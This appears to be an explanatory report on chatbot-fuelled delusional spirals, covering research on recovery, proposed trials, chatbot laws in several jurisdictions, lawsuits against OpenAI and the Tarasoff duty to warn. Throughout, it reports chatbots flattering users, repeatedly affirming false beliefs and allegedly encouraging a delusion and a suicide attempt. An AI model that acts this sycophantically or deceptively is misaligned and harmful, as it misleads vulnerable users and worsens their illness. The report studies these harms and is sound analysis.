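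For *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who had been through such spirals. Some had rejected the concerns of family and others around them. One had tried to get the chatbot to help analyse the spiral, and another planned to keep using chatbots because they were too useful for work to give up.

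Users who leave a chatbot may return to it. One user whose logs Moore and colleagues studied had realised that the chatbot might have lied, but went back to it because "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight".

In several of these accounts, the user encountered evidence that the original chatbot did not control, such as silence from experts, an empty meeting place or another model's response. A chatbot could encourage this by asking Nora where the Lattice predicts a twelfth stone, and suggesting that she decide what an empty field would mean before she goes to look. It could also suggest describing her theory in a few plain sentences to an archaeologist or a different chatbot. Both ideas are untested, and the accounts are biased in their favour, because a user whose second chatbot agreed with the delusion is unlikely to appear in a news story about recovery.

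Coming out of a false belief can be dangerous too. Brooks told Michigan Public that he was getting suicidal thoughts and felt deep shame once he learned that none of it was real. If an intervention had ended his belief quickly but left him alone that evening, it would still have counted as a success on any measure of belief. Follow-up is therefore part of the intervention, and a chatbot that has just admitted to misleading someone is poorly suited to provide it.

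### The missing outcomes and how to collect them

The largest collection of reports contains little information about recovery. Of the 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed, eight described recovery and 30 described continuing symptoms, so at least 147 recorded neither. The form for relatives included a question about harm but none about recovery. All eight recoveries were reported by the people who had recovered, while 24 of the 30 reports of continuing symptoms came from others, perhaps because people wait until they are better to write about themselves, whereas relatives write while someone is still unwell. Only three reports mentioned a chatbot challenging the person's beliefs, too few to compare with the rest.

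Morrin suggests asking people shortly after a conversation how certain they are, whether they would consider contrary evidence, how agitated they feel and how strongly they want to continue. Researchers would later check how they slept, how they behaved and whether they took up any support. Brooks's experience is a reason to measure shame and suicidal thoughts too. Morrin also proposes supervised experiments that compare different levels of sycophancy and different ways of ending a chat. Deliberately flattering people who are already deluded would be unethical, but it would be fair to compare two responses that both seem reasonable, such as gentle doubt with and without specific facts.

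Such a trial would need more patients than one hospital is likely to see. Suppose that half the people who receive the first response still hold the belief a month later, and that researchers want to detect a drop to 35% with the second. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about

7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.65) / (0.5 − 0.35)² ≈ 167 people,

or 334 in total before anyone drops out. The search at Vanderbilt found 28 patients whose psychosis chatbot use had worsened, in more than three years of records. Several health systems would have to recruit together, with clinicians on hand for anyone who got worse.

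A company could test the milder responses much sooner. OpenAI already gives different users different versions of its model, so it could randomly vary when break reminders appear and, with consent, ask people the next day how they slept. Participants wouldn't need a diagnosis. The trial could test whether reminders get people to go to bed, but not whether they end delusions.

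## Who is legally obliged to act

A company that ran such a trial would do more than any of the main chatbot laws requires. By December 2026, California, New York, the European Union and China all had rules to protect chatbot users, but none explicitly required companies to detect a growing false belief. Plaintiffs and state attorneys general are asking US courts to rule that older law on defective products, negligence and deceptive business practices imposes this duty. No court appears to have decided whether it does.

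Nearly all of the legal dispute is about companies. A model can't owe anyone a legal duty. Clinicians owe reasonable care to their own patients, but not to strangers who use chatbots. Nora's sister generally has no legal duty to help her, because American law imposes no general duty to rescue another adult. Agreeing to be someone's trusted contact probably doesn't change that.

### What the statutes require

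Each of these laws places its duties on the company that offers the chatbot.

| Law | What the company must detect | What must follow | Does it cover false beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, in force January 2026 | A user expressing suicidal thoughts or self-harm | A referral to a crisis service | No |
| New York, in force November 2025 | The same | The same | No |
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation in force February 2025 | Nothing about individual users | The company must not offer a system that manipulates people into significant harm | Possibly, in extreme cases |
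| China, in force July 2026 | Extreme emotions, threats to life, major financial loss, signs of dependence | Calming replies, a call to an emergency contact, or reminders, depending on the problem | Not by name, but it could cover some of their effects |

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars companies from offering a companion chatbot without a published protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. Companies must remind users to take a break every three hours only if they know the users are minors, so Allan Brooks, an adult, would have had no right to these reminders. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

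*New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) is more explicit about detection, requiring "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Companies must also tell all users, including adults, at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. Brooks would have received this reminder, but it doesn't contradict the belief that a chatbot is a conscious machine. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

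These laws may not cover an ordinary assistant such as ChatGPT. California's definition includes any chatbot *capable* of meeting a user's social needs and keeping up a relationship, which probably describes any assistant with memory. New York's covers only systems designed to simulate a lasting relationship, and it excludes those designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. OpenAI could argue that this exclusion applies to ChatGPT. Nora started with a research question, and the chatbot only gradually became her companion, though she was using the same product throughout.

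Washington State and Oregon adopted companion chatbot laws in 2026 that take effect in January 2027 and also focus on suicide, self-harm and minors. Other state laws concern chatbots that pose as clinicians. California's AB 489 bars AI companies from implying that a licensed professional provides the chatbot's output, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*. A 2025 Illinois law bars licensed therapists from letting AI detect a patient's emotions or mental state. It doesn't apply to ordinary ChatGPT users, but it shows that lawmakers worried about AI and mental health may restrict detection as well as require it.

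The EU's AI Act bans systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. ChatGPT flattered Brooks because of how OpenAI had trained it, not because anyone at the company wanted him to believe in his theory, and no court has yet decided whether such flattery counts as purposeful. The Act also bans exploiting a person's vulnerability due to age or disability, which might protect someone with a psychotic illness, and requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with AI.

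A new EU directive on product liability could matter more. Member states must apply it to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and allows people to claim for "medically recognised damage to psychological health". Under the directive, courts can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. Someone in Nora's position would still need a diagnosis, since a false belief on its own is not a medically recognised injury.

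China's rules come closest to addressing the problem. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they ban companies from "excessively catering to users", inducing dependency, damaging users' real relationships, and emotionally manipulating users into unreasonable decisions against their own interests. This is close to a legal duty to avoid making a false belief worse, and companies can comply without diagnosing anyone.

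Under China's rules, if a user shows extreme emotions, the company must respond with calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If it detects an emergency, such as suicidal intent or a major financial loss, it must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. A company might therefore have to call Nora's sister about the pension savings, but not about the stones. However, the rules exclude services for answering factual questions and for work, and the largest fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000).

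Chinese scholars have also criticised the rules. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (roughly, "Precise regulation of human-like AI interaction services"), 董 and 汪 (2026) object that the rules identify vulnerable people by a single criterion, and propose considering mental condition as well. That would better protect users with a known illness, but a company would first have to find out who was ill. In *价值嵌入与程序防御* (roughly, "Embedded values and procedural defence"), 辛 (2026) compares a draft of the Chinese rules with the two American laws. The American approach leaves adults to manage their own relationships with chatbots and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, whereas the Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable from the start.

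### What the attorneys general want

In December 2025, attorneys general from 42 US states and territories wrote to 13 AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They wanted the companies to:

- let independent experts test models before release and publish the results without the company's approval;
- publish timelines for detecting and responding to such outputs;
- promptly tell users who had received them, much as companies do after a data breach.

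These demands concern what the chatbot writes, so a company could meet them without judging whether any user was deluded. For instance, after Brooks reported his experience, OpenAI could have told him that ChatGPT had misled him. The letter has no legal force of its own, but it may matter in court because a company that received it will find it harder to argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user's brush with death* (So, 2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI released ChatGPT despite knowing of significant safety risks. Florida's attorney general had already opened a criminal investigation of the company by June, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026).

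Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the complaints, though filed separately, share lawyers and large identical passages. The states rely on consumer protection law, and much of their case concerns children. Iowa also alleges that ChatGPT encourages paranoia. OpenAI replied that it has built in protections for children, reminds users to take breaks and wants industry-wide policies (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

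In a consumer protection suit, a state usually has to show only that the company misled consumers, for example by presenting the product as safer than it was. It doesn't have to show that the chatbot caused a particular person's delusion, which is one of the hardest questions. But a company can correct a misleading claim without noticing anything about Nora, so winning such a suit would not by itself create a duty to detect false beliefs.

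A settlement with OpenAI could give the states safeguards that no legislature has passed. In August 2026, Meta settled with nearly every state for $18 billion and agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. The safeguards in an OpenAI settlement might also be mainly for children.

### The private lawsuits and their legal theories

On 6 November 2025, two plaintiffs' groups filed seven suits against OpenAI and Sam Altman. The central allegation is that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (MLex, *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts*, 2025). Four of the suits concern people who died, and survivors, including Brooks, filed the other three.

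The California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), an order of 3 February, brought these and other suits together in San Francisco. The twelve suits include one by the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son Stein-Erik Soelberg killed her. The estate is also suing Microsoft, alleging that it approved GPT-4o's release while knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short (Fortune, 2025).

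Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder, sued OpenAI in July 2026. He says he told ChatGPT about his diagnosis and medication, and that it then encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ and, later, his suicide attempt. If the logs confirm this, OpenAI can't easily argue that ChatGPT had no sign he was vulnerable. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, two of them on behalf of people who say months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them psychotic. Another plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on mental health treatment, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice*.

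Most of the claims rest on one of four theories.

| Theory | What the plaintiff must show | A difficulty with false beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The chatbot was less safe than ordinary users expect, or its risks outweighed its benefits | Many users like an agreeable chatbot |
| Failure to warn | The company knew, or could have known, of a danger and gave no adequate warning | A warning might not have prevented the spiral |
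| Negligence | The company owed the user reasonable care, fell short and so caused harm | Experts disagree about what a careful company would do |
| Consumer deception | The company misled people about the product | The claim concerns the company's statements, not its duty to notice |

Defective design looks like the most promising claim for someone like Brooks. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes how the family of a teenager who died by suicide argues that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. A plaintiff can also argue that a safer design was possible. GPT-5.4 did far better than GPT-4o in DelusionEval, so a less dangerous chatbot is possible now. A court would find it harder to decide whether OpenAI could have built one by May 2025.

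The failure-to-warn claim is weaker because warnings did not prevent every spiral in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues. OpenAI could therefore argue that a warning would not have helped a particular plaintiff. The plaintiff could answer that the family might also have learned from a real warning what to watch for.

Suicide cases have a legal advantage over delusion cases. Plaintiffs can sometimes prove negligence by showing that the defendant broke a law meant to prevent that kind of harm. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counts four suits that rely in this way on California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. No equivalent law forbids encouraging a delusion, so Brooks's lawyers have to persuade a court that OpenAI was careless by ordinary standards.

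### OpenAI's defences and the rulings so far

OpenAI's clearest argument against a duty to act comes from a woman's lawsuit over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. In a case over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI has blamed misuse of the product. The misuse defence would fit Brooks's case poorly, because asking ChatGPT about mathematics is an ordinary use of the product.

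Causation will be difficult to prove in almost every case. Soelberg had been ill for years, and Brooks smoked more cannabis as his stress grew. However, California law requires only that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, and a defendant can't escape liability merely because the victim was unusually fragile. Torous's distinction between a chatbot that sets off an illness and one that amplifies it therefore matters less in court than in a clinic. But the company has a much stronger defence if the chatbot was only the object of a delusion that would have developed anyway.

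Liability can also depend on the type of injury. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes a New York case in which a federal court dismissed claims about gambling addiction because state law required a physical injury for product liability. A chatbot user whose false beliefs led to three lost weeks, lost friendships and humiliation, but no physical injury, might lose a product liability claim there for the same reason.

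Companies can also invoke free speech and Section 230, a federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. Section 230 fits chatbots poorly because they compose their own replies. The best-known ruling on free speech came in May 2025, in a suit against Character.AI and Google over a teenager's suicide. Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed and wrote that the companies had failed to explain why words "strung together by an LLM" are speech, as Brittain (2025) reports in *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit*. She dismissed a claim of intentionally inflicting emotional distress, according to Futurism. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on the question.

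Two rulings in April 2026 came closer to addressing delusions, but neither decided whether OpenAI was liable. OpenAI asked a federal court to pause the suit by Soelberg's estate while the California cases continued. Judge Seeborg refused, partly because a failure-to-warn claim depends on which specific risks the company knew about, and those may differ between self-harm and harm to others (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*). By the same reasoning, showing that OpenAI knew some users were suicidal would not prove it knew its chatbot was strengthening false beliefs.

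In the other ruling, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account of Jane Doe's former boyfriend blocked and to give her lawyers his chat logs. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, OpenAI said it had suspended the account on 8 April 2026, when it first learned of the situation. Doe says she reported him in November 2025. When OpenAI learned of the situation matters because most theories of negligence depend on what the company knew and when.

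As KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* puts it, the families are still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

### The therapist's duty to protect

The best-known legal duty to act on what someone says in confidence arose from a killing in 1969. Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman the psychologist could readily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar, but they questioned him and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later.

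In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a potential victim if they determine, or should have determined by the standards of their profession, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. California later narrowed this duty. Therapists are now liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable person. They meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both that person and the police.

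This duty doesn't cover false beliefs, even when a therapist hears them. In 1978 a California appeal court refused to extend it to a psychiatrist who had not told a patient's parents that she was suicidal. A psychiatrist who heard about the stones from Nora would have to treat her competently but would have no duty to alert her sister, and confidentiality would normally forbid doing so. A company that had to report Nora's belief would therefore have a stricter reporting duty than her psychiatrist.

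Soelberg's case is harder because, although he believed that his mother had tried to poison him, the public chats contain no stated plan to kill her. Under California's present rule, a therapist who heard only what is in those chats would probably not have had to warn her. Doe has a stronger argument because the user had named her and she had complained to OpenAI herself. In 2004 a California appeal court held that a patient's threat can trigger a therapist's duty to warn even when a relative of the patient reports it. By analogy, a credible report from someone other than the user might count as notice to a company.

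A chatbot company also lacks the relationship that the *Tarasoff* court based its decision on. The law doesn't normally make one person responsible for controlling another, and the court made an exception because patients put themselves in a therapist's care. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the same court refused to impose a duty on church counsellors who had not referred a suicidal young man to a psychiatrist, even though some of them knew he had already attempted suicide. OpenAI could argue that it is even less like a therapist than those counsellors were.

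But the counsellors in *Nally* were human advisers with limited information. OpenAI had a verbatim record of about 300 hours of Brooks's conversations and could search all of it in minutes. A weekly therapist would need almost six years to spend that long with a patient. If foreseeability alone created a duty, companies would often have a stronger duty than therapists.

A company can store a conversation without knowing what is in it, though. As far as anyone knows, no employee read Brooks's chats while he was deluded, but an employee did review the account of Doe's former boyfriend. Courts have not settled the case in between, where a classifier flags a user but nobody looks at the flag. A court could treat the flag as the company's knowledge, because the company built the classifier, or as only a clue, because most flags for a rare problem are wrong.

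A duty to warn outsiders about flagged users would also produce a great many mistaken warnings. A therapist might have 50 patients and can question any of them the next day, whereas even an accurate detector could wrongly flag millions of ChatGPT users a week. Courts have no established professional standard for judging how reviewers should respond to a flag.

A court could still hold a company responsible for its chatbot's own replies. In *Tarasoff*, the danger came from the patient, Poddar, and the psychologist had not encouraged him, whereas ChatGPT repeatedly assured Brooks that his discoveries were real. Ordinary negligence and product law already cover people who help create a danger, and don't require a special relationship. The therapist's duty matters mainly for the separate question of whether the company must tell somebody else.

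### Whether liability encourages companies to look

If companies are liable only for what they know, they may be safest knowing very little. Two court rulings in the 1990s gave online services this incentive. In 1991 a federal court ruled for CompuServe, which didn't review what appeared on its forums. In 1995 a New York court held that its competitor Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Congress passed Section 230 the following year, in part so that moderating would not make services liable.

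A company's incentives depend on the rule a court adopts. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 100 users of a chatbot come to serious harm each year through delusional spirals, and that each successful claim costs the company $5 million. Monitoring costs $50 million a year. It flags 90 of the 100 users, and acting on the flags prevents harm to 45 of them.

| When the company must pay | Cost if it doesn't monitor | Cost if it monitors |
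|---|---|---|
| Only for harm to users it had flagged | $0 | $275 million |
| For harm that reasonable monitoring would have prevented | $225 million | $50 million |
| For all 100 harms, because the product was defective | $500 million | $325 million |

Under the first rule, monitoring prevents harm to 45 people but costs the company $275 million, because the company must still pay for the 45 flagged users it failed to help. Under the other two rules, monitoring saves the company money. The third rule also rewards a company for making its chatbot less flattering, even if it never monitors users.

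Actual law mixes these rules. Doe's claim relies heavily on what OpenAI knew. California's rules on negligence and failure to warn also cover dangers that a company should or could have known about, which makes deliberate ignorance risky. What a company avoided learning may come out anyway, because a plaintiff's expert can analyse the transcript later, as Adler did using OpenAI's own classifiers. A jury might be harsher on a company that had the tools and chose not to use them.

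A company's research and product improvements can still become evidence against it. Plaintiffs can quote OpenAI's estimate of how many users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in court. California generally doesn't let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove negligence, but its Supreme Court decided in 1974 that this protection doesn't extend to strict liability for a defective product. Lawyers could therefore try to use GPT-5's better replies as evidence that GPT-4o was defective. This is a poor reason not to improve a chatbot, but it might lead a cautious legal department to publish fewer test results.

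Reporting rules can have a similar effect. An earlier draft of California's chatbot law would have required regular outside audits and a yearly count of how often a company detected suicidal thoughts. The final law instead requires a count of referrals to crisis services, starting in July 2027. A company with a better detector will report a larger number and may look more dangerous than a competitor that barely checks.

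Liability can also push companies to report too much. If a company risks a lawsuit whenever it fails to warn but almost never when it warns by mistake, it will tend to warn. The person harmed by a mistaken warning is usually the user. The Guardian (2026) reported that about 30 more suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting were filed in September 2026, and each one adds to the pressure on companies to report.

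Evidence on therapists' duty to warn suggests that requiring chatbot companies to report users could do harm. In a 2014 paper, the economist Griffin Edwards compared US states and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have said less, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. The estimate is far from conclusive because states differ in many other ways, but chatbot users could also say less if they expected the company to report them.

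Lawmakers could reduce both problems by requiring companies to make reasonable efforts to look, as New York does for suicide, and by protecting those that respond sensibly to what they find. California already gives this protection to therapists who warn the victim and the police. For false beliefs, the protected response would have to be much milder, such as switching Nora to a less flattering model. A legislature would have to decide what counts as a sensible response before there is good evidence about which responses help.
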